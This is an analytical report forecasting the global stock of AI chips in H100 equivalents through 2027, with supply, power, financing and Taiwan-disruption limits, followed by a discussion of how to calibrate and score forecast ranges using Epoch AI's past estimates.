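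If Nvidia and Google sold 7.8 million H100e in the third quarter and other makers sold 1.2 million, and sales then grew by another 26%, the total would reach about 55 million by the end of 2026. If the slower growth of early 2026 continued instead, the total would be 51 million. A central forecast of 53 million seems fair, which means 31 million added in 2026, or 2.1 times as much as in 2025.

Retirements barely affect these totals. Google says in its results that servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years (quoted in Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Even if every chip lasted only three years, by the end of 2027 owners would have retired only the chips sold through 2024, about 7 million H100e, or 6% of a stock of 110 million. Retirements would matter much more if sales stopped growing, because the chips leaving service would then be a large share of those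 entering it.

Retiring chips early can increase computing capacity when electricity is scarce. An owner with no spare electricity could get about 75% more computing capacity by replacing Hopper chips with Blackwell ones, which do more computation per watt. The owner might move the old chips to another site rather than scrap them.

### Limits on chips and money

Extending the trend for another year gives 62–78 million H100e of additions in 2027, at growth of 2 to 2.5 times. The next step is to ask whether suppliers can make that many chips, power them and pay for them:

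additions = the smallest of what chips, power and money allow

Demand forecasts often leave out supply constraints. In the fastest scenario of *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video, the volume of generated video grows 60-fold between 2026 and 2030, and the number of GPUs grows with it. The study's model has no supply constraints, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

The packaging forecasts in the previous section give a rough limit on chip supply. TSMC's planned growth to 227,000 wafers a month would provide about 2 million wafers in 2027, enough for 21 million chips. DIGITIMES expects 26 million chips, including those that other companies package. Nvidia's and Google's recent sales average about 3 H100e per chip, so the two forecasts imply 62–78 million H100e. The match with the trend is a coincidence, but it suggests that packaging alone wouldn't stop the trend in 2027,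 though a memory shortage still could.

For money, the starting point is what the largest buyers plan to spend. Fitzgerald puts the 2026 capex guidance of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion, and thinks $1 trillion is likely for 2027. That would be a 37% increase. Epoch AI estimates that chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so:

1.37 × 1.30 × 31 million ≈ 55 million H100e

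If spending rises by the 63% that Nvidia's Colette Kress expects from the five largest cloud companies, the result is 66 million. If spending stayed flat, it would still be 40 million, and the stock would grow by about three-quarters in a year. Compute can therefore keep growing after capex stops growing. All three figures would be lower if memory prices kept costs from improving as usual.

Forecasters can also convert spending to capacity using the cost per gigawatt, but this figure goes out of date quickly. S&P Global (2026) gives a capital cost of $25–30 billion per gigawatt as of September 2025, and Epoch AI puts the New Carlisle site at $35 billion for 1.1 GW. Huang's figure for a site with Rubin systems was $60 billion per gigawatt. At the midpoint of S&P Global's range, $1 trillion would build about 36 GW. At Huang's figure, it would build only 17 GW, though each gigawatt would do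 more computation.

### When cash flow runs out

Until recently the cloud companies paid for nearly all of this from their own operations. Epoch AI compared the capex of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment. From the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, capex grew about 70% a year and cash flow 23%. On those trends, the two would cross in about the third quarter of 2026:

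years until crossing = ln(cash flow ÷ capex) ÷ ln(1.70 ÷ 1.23)

A 10% error in either amount moves the date by three and a half months. Epoch AI's estimate fell anywhere between the second and fourth quarters, depending on where the cash-flow fit started.

| Company | Crossing date on trend | What has happened since or by then |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already past | Capex was 174% of operating cash flow in the year to May 2026 |
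| Amazon | About mid-2026 | Negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | Negative by $9.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | Negative in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | Still positive in the third quarter of 2026 |

Oracle's ratio comes from a Reuters analysis carried in Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026), and the third-quarter results come from Fitzgerald. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex, so it turns negative when capex exceeds operating cash flow. Alphabet crossed that point two quarters early and Meta a full year early. One quarter doesn't establish a trend, though, and Alphabet's result also reflected a European Commission fine and the cost of building up TPU stock to sell. Advisor Perspectives (2026)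 puts the combined crossing in the second quarter, but by Fitzgerald's figures the four largest companies still had $62 billion of free cash flow over the twelve months to September, 70% less than a year earlier.

A company with negative free cash flow can still buy chips by spending its savings or raising money from investors. Meta still had more than $82 billion in cash and securities, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026). The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon sold bonds. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026).

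*Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports an analyst's projection that the four largest companies will spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, $600 billion more than they generate. The $600 billion estimate looks too low, because the companies' guidance for 2026 and Fitzgerald's $1 trillion for 2027 already total $1.73 trillion, which would leave only $70 billion for 2028.

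Suppose that $300 billion of the $1 trillion in 2027 capex needs to come from outside investors, but they provide only $150 billion. Capex would then be $850 billion, and the formula above would give 47 million H100e instead of 55 million. A partial loss of outside finance would slow the buildout but not stop it. The damage would be worse at companies that depend more on borrowing, such as Oracle. It would also be worse if the cloud companies' customers ran short of money too.

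Analysts' capex forecasts have been a poor guide to the upper limit. Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* reports that forecasts for the five companies' 2027 capex had risen by an average of 183% since the first estimates, compared with a typical revision of 33% over the past decade. Cuts to spending plans also need careful interpretation, because they can reflect a physical limit rather than a shortage of money. Microsoft, for example, lowered its 2026 guidance by $5 billion in October because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

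### Power and local consent

Power is the hardest limit to quantify. The research firm Gartner estimates that AI servers used 95 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025 and will use 175 TWh in 2026 and 258 TWh in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. The annual increase barely changes, from 80 to 83 TWh. If new capacity follows the same pattern and computing power per watt improves by 40% a year, as it has at the largest sites, annual additions of computing power would grow 1.45-fold, to 45 million H100e.

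Gartner's figures are probably too low. An extra 80 TWh a year is about 9 GW of average use, or 13 GW of capacity at a typical load of 70%, but the chips sold between mid-2025 and mid-2026 needed about 19 GW. If power additions instead grow by half in 2027, they could support 65 million H100e.

Mytton points out in *AI data center energy in 2026* that published energy forecasts rely on proxies such as equipment shipments and project pipelines. A power forecast based on expected server shipments can't serve as an independent limit on those shipments. To set such a limit, an analyst needs evidence about electricity supply itself, such as approved grid connections and deliveries of turbines and transformers.

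IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that supplies of turbines, transformers and advanced chips tightened over the past year, and that the number of projects was delaying grid connections and approvals. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* concludes that these bottlenecks make the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, but that investment in removing them could allow faster growth after 2030.

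Local opposition is a newer limit. In November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every ballot measure about them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), which cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

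Local opposition has probably had little effect on world supply so far, because developers can build elsewhere and the measures mostly concern sites that would open later. If the United States gets 70% of 50 million H100e of new computing power, and opposition delays 10% of that share beyond the end of 2027, the delay would affect 3.5 million H100e, or about 3% of the stock. A state or national moratorium would matter far more than restrictions in individual towns, because it would remove the nearby alternatives.

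### A disruption in Taiwan

Dean puts TSMC's share of advanced chip production at about 90%. If a blockade, war or earthquake stopped production in Taiwan for all of 2027, compute additions that year could fall from 50 million H100e to around 5 million, plus any finished chips that had already left the island. TSMC's factory in Arizona would help little at first, since its wafers go to Taiwan for packaging.

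Such an event doesn't fit into an ordinary range. Suppose, for illustration, that its probability is 3% a year. In a one-year forecast, it would lower the average by about 1.4 million H100e and leave the median almost unchanged. Over five years, the probability would reach 14%, so the low end of a 90% range should assume the event happens. It is clearest to present a central forecast and a separate disruption scenario, each with its probability.

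In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the AI compute buildout, though it could slow data centre construction and Gulf investment in AI.

### Combining the limits with the trend

| Limit on additions in 2027 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 62M | 70M | 78M |
| Power | 45M | 55M | 65M |
| Money | 40M | 55M | 66M |

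The smallest central value, 55 million H100e, is too high a forecast because if either power or money turns out lower than expected, it becomes the limit, and having more of the other doesn't raise supply. A Monte Carlo simulation that keeps the smallest limit in each run accounts for this. With independent errors of a factor of 1.3 either way, its median is about 50 million H100e. If the errors moved together, the median would be closer to 55 million.

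Adding 50 million H100e to the 53 million expected for the end of 2026 gives 103 million at the end of 2027. The trend alone gives about 123 million, and it deserves some weight because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated spending. A geometric mean that gives the estimate based on the limits twice the weight of the trend is about 110 million, the same as the slowest row of the original projection. The weights are a judgement, but any choice would leave the result between 103 and 123 million.

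### Published long-range projections

An analyst can test projections from Dean and three other sources against 2026 figures. The other sources are Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which is part of a 2026 scenario about Europe and AI; Enverus, an energy research firm; and Omdia, a technology research firm whose projection dates from August 2025.

| Source | Projection | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
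| Dean | 100M H100e at the end of 2027 | Chip efficiency grows 1.35× a year and production 1.65× |
| Europe 2031 | About 370 GW of AI capacity by 2031 | Annual growth slows from 2.2× to 1.25× |
| Enverus | AI chip output of 25 GW a year by 2030, with a range of 18–35 GW | Packaging limits output in the near term |
| Omdia | $286 billion of AI chips a year by 2030 | Growth was already peaking in 2025 |

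Dean's forecast has held up well but was too low at first. Dean projected 18 million H100e at the end of 2025 and 40 million a year later, while the estimates in this report are 22 million and 53 million. The forecast of 100 million for 2027 could still be close, because Dean expected additions to speed up that year and limits on power and money may now slow them.

Omdia's forecast for 2030 has already proved too low. Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware alone was about $89 billion in its latest quarter, an annual rate of $356 billion, which is well above what Omdia expected from the whole market in 2030. S&P Global's (2026) forecast may also be too low. It projects $868 billion in revenue from AI infrastructure for training and inference in 2030, less than four companies may spend on capex in 2027, although their capex also covers buildings and equipment for other uses.

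Enverus's projection of 25 GW of AI chip output in 2030 also looks low. Enverus puts output in 2023 at about 1.2 GW, close to the 1.1 GW total of the chips' power ratings in Epoch AI's table, so it is probably counting the chips' rated power rather than the power used by whole data centres. At about 500 watts of rated power per H100e, sales of 9 million H100e a quarter come to 18 GW a year, so output would need to grow by less than 10% a year to reach 25 GW.

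Europe 2031 checks its forecast against the number of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips. It assumes about 700 machines by 2031, enough to make 780–870 GW of AI chips from 2026 onwards if they made nothing else. The forecast growth from 30 GW to 373 GW would take 39–44% of that capacity. Enverus expects AI's share of EUV use to reach only about 30% by 2030, up from 20–25% in 2025. At a 30% share throughout, the total would be 264–291 GW, including the initial 30 GW. Which share is more realistic depends largely on whether AI companies can outbid phone and computer makers for wafers, as they have begun to do.

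Electricity forecasts are far lower than Europe 2031's figure, which implies about 300 GW of AI capacity in 2030 if capacity grows 1.25-fold in the final year. TechRadar's *Could data center growth halt by 2030?* reports Gartner's estimate of 290 GW for all data centres. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey in which the median expert expected AI to use 7.4% of American electricity by the end of 2030. If the United States uses about 4,500 TWh a year by then and has 70% of the world's AI capacity, that forecast implies roughly 80 GW of AI capacity worldwide.

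World capacity was already about 34 GW in late 2026, so reaching only 80 GW in 2030 would require growth to slow abruptly to about 24% a year. Reaching 300 GW that year would require the power industry to serve AI at a pace it has never managed. Epoch AI argues that growth should slow somewhat because investors prefer to see the returns from one stage of expansion before paying for the next, and each larger stage takes longer to build. Between 100 and 250 GW seems more plausible than either extreme, but the current data can't narrow that range much.

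### Events that force a revision

Writing down the triggers in advance makes it harder to explain away bad news or overreact to a headline. These would suit the forecast of 110 million H100e:

| Event | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies give capex guidance for 2027 | Move the money limit by about 5M H100e for each $100 billion above or below $1 trillion |
| Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to January 2027 differs from its outlook by more than 10% | Redo the estimate of current sales |
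| Epoch AI revises its past sales figures | Change the starting stock and additions to match |
| Growth in quarterly sales leaves the range of 2 to 3 times a year | Fit the trend again, with several windows |
| A large cloud company cuts capex because it can't raise money | Use 40M or less as the money limit |
| A large state or a country halts data centre construction | Delay the affected sites and lower the power limit |
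| Production in Taiwan stops for more than a month | Switch to the disruption scenario |

Announcements of new multi-gigawatt campuses shouldn't be on the list. A campus announced in December 2026 is unlikely to open before 2028, and the forecast already assumes that companies will keep building. The capex guidance due in early 2027 will be more useful, because it covers the forecast year and comes from the companies that will pay for the chips.

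## Deciding how wide the range should be

The forecast of 110 million H100e for the end of 2027 needs a range. The best guide to its width is how far earlier estimates missed. We can compare Epoch AI's sales database with totals that companies have disclosed in three cases.

| Chip | Epoch AI's estimate | Company's figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper, through October 2025 | 4.3M | 4M | 1.08 times too high |
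| Nvidia Blackwell, through October 2025 | 2.54M | 3M | 1.18 times too low |
| Amazon Trainium2, through 2025 | 2.5M at first | 1.4M | 1.79 times too high |

To find the typical error, take the logarithm of each factor, square it, average the squares and take the root:

√((0.07² + 0.17² + 0.58²) ÷ 3) ≈ 0.35

The typical error is a factor of about 1.4. If errors follow a bell curve on the log scale, a 90% range extends 1.645 times the typical error in either direction on that scale, which is a factor of 1.8.

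Three cases are too few to estimate the typical error precisely. They are statistically consistent with a factor anywhere from 1.2 to 2.8, and without Trainium2 the estimate would be only 1.14. The Hopper comparison also isn't a fully independent test, because Epoch AI adjusted its prices after seeing Nvidia's total. If past and future errors come from the same process, the next one falls between the smallest and largest of *n* past errors with probability (*n* − 1) ÷ (*n* + 1). That probability is 50% with three cases, and reaching 90% takes 19.

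The right width also depends on the quantity being estimated. Epoch AI estimated too many Nvidia Hoppers and too few Blackwells, so its total for both generations, 6.84 million chips, is only 2% below Nvidia's 7 million. In H100 equivalents the total is about 7% low, because Blackwells are faster. The Trainium2 error was large for Amazon but came to only about 4% of world computing power.

### The Trainium2 error

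Epoch AI published its first Trainium2 estimate in early January 2026, a month before Amazon gave a precise total. It worked outwards from Amazon's New Carlisle and Mississippi campuses, which serve Anthropic. Epoch AI later wrote up a version of the method with these inputs:

| Input | Central value | 90% range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips at New Carlisle | 714,000 | 500,000–1M | Satellite images and Amazon's statements |
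| Chips in Mississippi | 320,000 | 190,000–540,000 | Satellite images |
| The two sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips | about 77% | 70–85% | SemiAnalysis's estimate of Anthropic's earlier capacity |
| Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 chips | about 73% | 60–90% | Mostly a guess |

The total is the number of chips at the two sites divided by both shares:

(714,000 + 320,000) ÷ (0.77 × 0.73) ≈ 1.8 million

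Epoch AI's simulation gives 1.9 million Trainium2 chips. The satellite evidence supports a minimum of about 1 million, and the rest of the estimate depends on the assumed shares. Setting both shares to their lowest values gives 2.5 million, the same as the first published estimate. That estimate was right only if the two sites held about 41% of all Trainium2 chips, but Amazon's total of 1.4 million implies they held 74%.

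It still isn't clear which input was most wrong. Amazon says that Claude runs on more than 1 million Trainium2 chips, which would be at least 71% of 1.4 million. The central guess for Anthropic's share was therefore probably about right. The site counts may have been too high. When Amazon reported its results in February 2026, Converge Digest described the project as a 500,000-chip cluster. With 500,000 chips at New Carlisle and the same shares, the formula gives 1.46 million. But Converge Digest may have been repeating what Amazon said in October, when the site was smaller.

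The simulation's 90% range was 1.3 to 2.7 million, which only just includes the true figure of 1.4 million. If the site counts were correct, both shares had to be near the top of their ranges for the total to be this low. Epoch AI treated the two shares as independent, so the simulation rarely drew high values for both, and only about 8% of its results would have been below 1.4 million. Epoch AI also wrote up this range after Amazon's disclosure, so it wasn't a blind test. If the first estimate had been given the factor of 1.5 that is typical of Epoch AI's database, its range would have been 1.7 to 3.8 million, which excludes the true figure.

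Morgan Stanley made a more accurate forecast from different evidence. In February 2025, it used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast that Amazon would get 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Adding the roughly 300,000 that Epoch AI now assigns to 2024 gives 1.4 million across the two years. One success doesn't make packaging allocations a reliable guide, but such a large gap between the two methods' estimates was a reason for a wider range.

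Even the disclosed figure needs a small range. Amazon said that 1.4 million chips had "landed", which could mean delivered or running, and it said this five weeks after the end of the year. Epoch AI suggests allowing about 10% for this. Converge Digest's report changed "landed" to "deployed", so an analyst who read only that report wouldn't have seen the ambiguity.

### Errors in revenue and spending forecasts

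Forecasts of Nvidia's revenue provide many more tests, starting with the company's own. REX Shares' *NVIDIA Earnings* (2026) compares 14 quarterly outlooks with the results. Revenue exceeded the midpoint of Nvidia's outlook every time, by 2.5% to 22.8% and by 8.1% on average. The gaps were largest early in the boom, and Fortune (2024) put the average at 13% by mid-2024.

Nvidia usually attaches a band of plus or minus 2% to its outlook. All 14 results were above that band, and so was the next one, at 7% above the midpoint. For the quarter to January 2027, Nvidia widened the band to 3% around $130 billion, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). A 3% band would have contained one of the 15 earlier results. An analyst should base the range on past errors instead of Nvidia's band. The last seven results were 2.5% to 7.3% above the midpoint, which gives a range of $133–139 billion,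 with a 75% chance of containing the result by the rule above.

Forecast errors grow quickly with the horizon. *Nvidia earnings preview* (Otto, 2026) shows that in June 2025 analysts expected $56.4 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter to July 2026. Their forecast had risen to $85.7 billion by the week of the results, and the actual figure was $89 billion, according to *Nvidia postQ* (Kyal, 2026). S&P Global (2025) reports a similar rise in the forecast for the quarter to January 2025, from $22.2 billion to $34 billion in about a year.

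The table adds full-year forecasts. The results and guidance come from NVIDIA's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Fitzgerald, Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) and MBI Deep Dives' *Nvidia Climbing the Wall of Worries* (2026).

| Quantity | When analysts forecast it | Forecast | Result or latest guidance | Ratio | Source of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
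| Nvidia data-centre revenue, quarter to July 2026 | June 2025 | $56.4B | $89.0B | 1.6 | Kyal |
| Nvidia data-centre revenue, year to January 2026 | January 2025 | $170.8B | $194B | 1.14 | NVIDIA |
| Growth in cloud companies' capex, 2024 and 2025 | Start of each year | about 20% | over 50% | over 1.25 | Goldman Sachs |
| Cloud companies' capex, 2026 | December 2025 | $527B | $720–740B | about 1.4 | Fitzgerald |
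| Nvidia revenue, year to January 2028 | About August 2025 | $310B | about $700B | 2.3 | MBI Deep Dives |

The 2026 capex ratio is probably a little too low, because Fitzgerald counts only four companies and Goldman Sachs may count more. Forecasts of physical capacity were also wrong. *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough*, Creative Strategies' review of its own mistakes, reports that estimates of packaging capacity for 2025 rose from 25,000–30,000 wafers a month to more than 80,000.

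The range of analysts' forecasts was a better guide to the uncertainty than their average. In February 2024, their forecasts for Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the year to January 2025 ran from $65.4 billion to $121.2 billion, according to S&P Global. Actual revenue was $115.3 billion, inside that range but close to the top.

Every forecast in the table was too low. An analyst who expects this bias to continue should raise the central forecast as well as widen the range. But these misses all reflect one surprise, the strength of demand for AI, so they are closer to one observation than to five. The record also starts in 2023 and doesn't include a bust, when forecasts would be too high.

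An error in a spending forecast can also overstate the error in chips, because part of it may come from price changes. In spring 2026 Microsoft set a capex budget of $190 billion, $38 billion more than analysts had expected on average. The company attributed $25 billion of the budget to higher prices for memory and other components, according to Tom's Hardware's *Skyrocketing component prices push Big Tech capex to record $725 billion* (2026). If the analysts had not allowed for those price rises, about two-thirds of the $38 billion difference reflects higher prices rather than additional hardware.

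### Why simulated ranges come out too narrow

A Monte Carlo simulation covers only the uncertainty that the analyst puts into it, and three kinds often get left out.

One is the chance that several inputs are wrong in the same direction. If *n* inputs are each uncertain by a factor *f*, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then the uncertainty of their product is:

ln *F* = ln *f* × √(*n*(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ))

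In the earlier example of three inputs, each uncertain by a factor of 1.5, a correlation of 0.5 between each pair raises the combined uncertainty from a factor of 2.0 to 2.7.

The width of the range for a total also depends on whether the errors in its parts are correlated. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 0.95–1.58 million H100e of Nvidia chips and 3.07–4.55 million of TPUs at the end of 2025. It draws the two independently, which gives a total of 4.25–5.85 million. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the range would be 4.0–6.1 million, about a third wider. Epoch AI says the errors could also offset each other, since money Google spends on Nvidia chips is not available for TPUs. It assumes a correlation of 0.5 between some other inputs, such as the shares of Google's cloud and internal compute that DeepMind uses.

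Several inputs may also come from one source. SemiAnalysis supplied Epoch AI with evidence on when Anthropic's Trainium2 chips arrived, who else used them and how fast production grew. It also provides evidence on H100 prices, rental prices, Huawei's output and the split of Meta's compute. In its own article on Amazon's campuses, SemiAnalysis expected just under a million Trainium2 chips at the largest campus. Rough agreement between Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis about Trainium was therefore weak evidence that either was right.

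The third omission is uncertainty about what a figure means. A simulation might allow for rounding in "1.4 million chips landed" but assume that "landed" means delivered. It also can't allow for mistakes in its own code, such as the price bug that Epoch AI found in its Nvidia model.

People also choose the ranges for the inputs, and studies show that people tend to make their ranges too narrow. Alpert and Raiffa (1982), in *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors*, asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to factual questions. More than 40% of the answers fell outside the ranges. Feedback roughly halved that share, but it remained far above 2%. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, collected stock market forecasts from finance executives over about a decade. The executives' 80% ranges contained the actual return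 only 36% of the time.

If the errors in both studies followed a bell curve around the middle of the range, people would have needed ranges nearly three times as wide. AI hardware analysts have more evidence about chip prices than those subjects had about their questions, so tripling every range would be excessive. An easier remedy is to estimate the low and high ends separately. Soll and Klayman (2004) found in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* that people gave better ranges when they did this.

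Epoch AI's estimate of the B200's price shows that a range can be too narrow even after an analyst widens it. The evidence pointed to $35,000–40,000, which Epoch AI thought reasonable as a range with a 50% chance of containing the price. It then widened this to $33,000–42,000 for its full range. But a bell curve on a log scale with half its probability between $35,000 and $40,000 has a 90% range of about $32,000–44,000.

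The difference between the two ranges may have mattered. If price alone explains why Epoch AI counted too few Blackwells, then the B200 sold for about $31,500 on average, which is below the published range and at the edge of the wider one. Epoch AI lists other possible explanations, including that it split revenue incorrectly between chip generations.

### When a figure has two meanings

When a definition is unclear, a simulation can account for the doubt by using each reading in some of its runs. Epoch AI does this with OpenAI's 1.9 GW, treating it as IT power (give or take 5%) in 90% of runs and as facility power in the other 10%.

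Reading the power figure as IT power gives 1.73 million H100e, while reading it as facility power, at a PUE of 1.37 (the middle of Epoch AI's range), gives 1.27 million. Mixing runs from both readings keeps the central estimate near 1.73 million but makes the low end much lower. Averaging the readings would be a mistake, because the weighted average of 1.68 million fits neither one and would barely widen the range.

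The bottom of the 90% range cuts off the lowest 5% of runs. When 10% of runs use the lower reading, this cutoff is roughly the middle of that reading, or 1 ÷ 1.37 = 0.73 times the stated power. The table shows how the result changes with the probability of the lower reading.

| Chance that 1.9 GW is facility power | Bottom of the 90% range, as a share of 1.9 GW |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 |
| 4% | 0.93 |
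| 10% | 0.73 |
| 20% | 0.67 |

The 90% range widens sharply as the probability of the second reading rises from 4% to 10%. Once that probability passes 5%, its exact value matters much less than including the reading at all. Below 5%, the range barely reflects the second reading, so the analyst should mention it separately.

### Updating on a leak

A leaked figure should change an estimate according to how much more likely the leak would be if one answer were true than if another were. The ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio:

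odds after the leak = odds before × likelihood ratio

In a memo to investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. The memo makes a good exercise because OpenAI had a reason to make its rival look small. In this example, an analyst considers only three possible values for the true capacity, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.9 GW. Before the memo, the analyst judged from Anthropic's spending that 1.0 and 1.4 GW were equally plausible and 1.9 GW was less plausible. The probabilities in the table are illustrative.

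| True capacity | Before the memo | Chance OpenAI writes 1.4 GW, if neutral | After, if neutral | Chance OpenAI writes 1.4 GW, if it wants to understate | After, with that motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 GW | 40% | 10% | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| 1.4 GW | 40% | 50% | 77% | 35% | 67% |
| 1.9 GW | 20% | 10% | 8% | 25% | 24% |

For a neutral source, the likelihood ratio between 1.4 and 1.0 GW is 50 ÷ 10 = 5, so even odds become 5 to 1. The motive raises that ratio to 7, because a company that wants to understate a rival's capacity is unlikely to overstate it. But it also makes the memo much weaker evidence against 1.9 GW, whose probability triples from 8% to 24%. Knowing about this bias therefore makes the leak stronger evidence against lower capacities and weaker evidence against higher ones.

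OpenAI might have understated Anthropic's capacity, or it might have exaggerated that capacity so that investors would pay for more of OpenAI's own. An analyst who can't tell which should spread the probability more widely in both directions, as Epoch AI does with its range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. Other evidence can limit the top of the range. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that OpenAI had significantly more compute than Anthropic, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money in 2025.

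News reports that repeat the memo add no evidence about the true capacity. If a second newspaper would print the 1.4 GW figure whatever the true capacity was, its report has a likelihood ratio of 1.

### When silence is evidence

The same arithmetic works when a company says nothing. Its silence is informative only if it would have been more likely to speak under one answer than under another. Nvidia doesn't regularly publish the number of chips it sells, so an analyst can learn almost nothing from the lack of a figure in any one quarter.

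Intel's silence about its Gaudi AI chips is more revealing. The company missed a $500 million sales target in 2024, then suggested it would sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025. Epoch AI found no separately reported Gaudi revenue after that. Suppose an analyst gave Intel a 40% chance of reaching the new target, and expected a 20% chance of silence if it succeeded and a 90% chance if it failed. The silence lowers the odds of success from 0.67 to 0.67 × 20/90 = 0.15, or a probability of 13%. Intel also wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory in mid-2025, which lowers the probability further.

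The number a company chooses to publicize can also suggest an upper limit. In December 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that more than 1 million Trainium2 chips were in production, according to iTiger's *Amazon CEO Reveals Over 1 Million Trainium Chips in Production*. Jassy was promoting the chip, so he would probably have said "over 2 million" if there had been 2.5 million.

Suppose an analyst had thought a total of 2.5 million chips three times as likely as 1.3 million. If Jassy had a 60% chance of saying "over 1 million" at the lower total and a 10% chance at the higher one, the likelihood ratio is 6, and the odds become 2 to 1 in favour of 1.3 million. The 10% allows for the possibility that Jassy meant only chips already running. This inference is easier to make in hindsight, but the remark came a month before Epoch AI's first estimate. Epoch AI uses similar reasoning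 elsewhere, treating Amazon's "over 1.4 million" as a sign that the total was below 1.5 million.

The three comparisons at the start of this section are not a random sample, because companies choose what to reveal. Nvidia and Amazon published totals for chips that had sold well, and Anthropic corrected outsiders' guesses about Claude's training compute when they were too high. Nobody has been able to check estimates for less successful chips. An error rate calculated from voluntary disclosures may therefore be a poor guide to the untested estimates.

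### A range for the end of 2027

The forecast of 110 million H100e consists of 53 million at the end of 2026 and 57 million added in 2027. Suppose that Nvidia accounts for 35 million of the 53 million, uncertain by a factor of 1.2, while Google's TPUs account for 10 million and all other chips for 8 million, each uncertain by a factor of 1.5. Nvidia gets the narrowest range because estimates of its chips have the best evidence and the smallest past errors.

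Those factors mean errors of about 6.4, 4.1 and 3.2 million either way. The combined error would be 8.2 million if they were independent and 13.7 million if they all moved together. They are probably not fully independent, because the estimates share sources and all depend on prices. A factor of 1.3 for the whole stock therefore seems sensible, which gives a range of 41–69 million.

The 2027 additions need a wider range. Analysts' forecasts of Nvidia's quarterly revenue about a year ahead missed by factors of 1.5 to 1.6, so a factor of 1.6 in either direction is reasonable. That gives a range of 36–91 million.

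The 90% range for the total at the end of 2027 is about 84–147 million if errors in the two parts are independent, and 76–160 million if they move together. The wider range, about a factor of 1.5 either way, is safer because an analyst who underestimates current sales will usually underestimate next year's as well.

This range leaves out the separate scenario of a halt to production in Taiwan, which could keep the total below 60 million.

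### Scoring forecasts and recording revisions

The simplest test of a set of ranges is coverage, the share that contain the true value. It takes many forecasts to learn much from coverage. A forecaster whose 90% ranges contain the true value 90% of the time has a 27% chance of missing at least once in three forecasts. One whose 90% ranges contain it only 70% of the time has a 15% chance of getting at least nine out of ten right. A dozen forecasts from the same boom also provide much less evidence than a dozen independent ones.

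Coverage alone rewards ranges so wide that they are useless. A proper scoring rule avoids this because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2007) describe one for ranges in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. For a 90% range on the log scale, it is:

score = ln(top ÷ bottom) + 20 × ln(factor by which the result falls outside)

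A lower score is better. The first term increases with the width of the range. The second is zero when the range contains the result and adds a large penalty when it doesn't. The table uses the same width for all three of Epoch AI's estimates.

| Range in either direction | Estimates that contain the disclosed figure | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| A factor of 1.16 | 1 of 3 | 3.3 |
| A factor of 1.5 | 2 of 3 | 2.0 |
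| A factor of 1.8 | 3 of 3 | 1.2 |
| A factor of 2 | 3 of 3 | 1.4 |
| A factor of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2.2 |

A factor of 1.8 scores best only because it is just wide enough for Trainium2. A factor of about 1.2 would have been enough for the two Nvidia estimates alone. An analyst should keep separate records for chips with good revenue data and for chips whose totals depend on guesses about customers.

Revisions to past estimates help show how wide a range should be, even if the true figure is never published. Epoch AI keeps a public changelog with the date of each revision and the reason for it. One revision raised its estimate of TPU computing power by 36%, and another cut its estimate of the number of Trainium2 chips by 44%. A range of a factor of 1.5 in either direction would have covered the first change but not the second. A forecaster should count a revised estimate that falls outside the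 old range as a miss.

The direction of revisions also matters, because forecasters who use all the available evidence are as likely to revise down as up. Analysts raised their forecast of 2026 capex from $465 billion to $527 billion during one earnings season in late 2025. The four companies' own guidance then totaled more than $640 billion in January 2026 and $720–745 billion in July, before falling slightly in October. Anyone who recorded these revisions would have noticed by spring that the forecasts were adjusting too slowly. A change of method, such as the later starting date that lowered Epoch AI's growth trend, needs a separate entry so that nobody mistakes it for new information about the chips.

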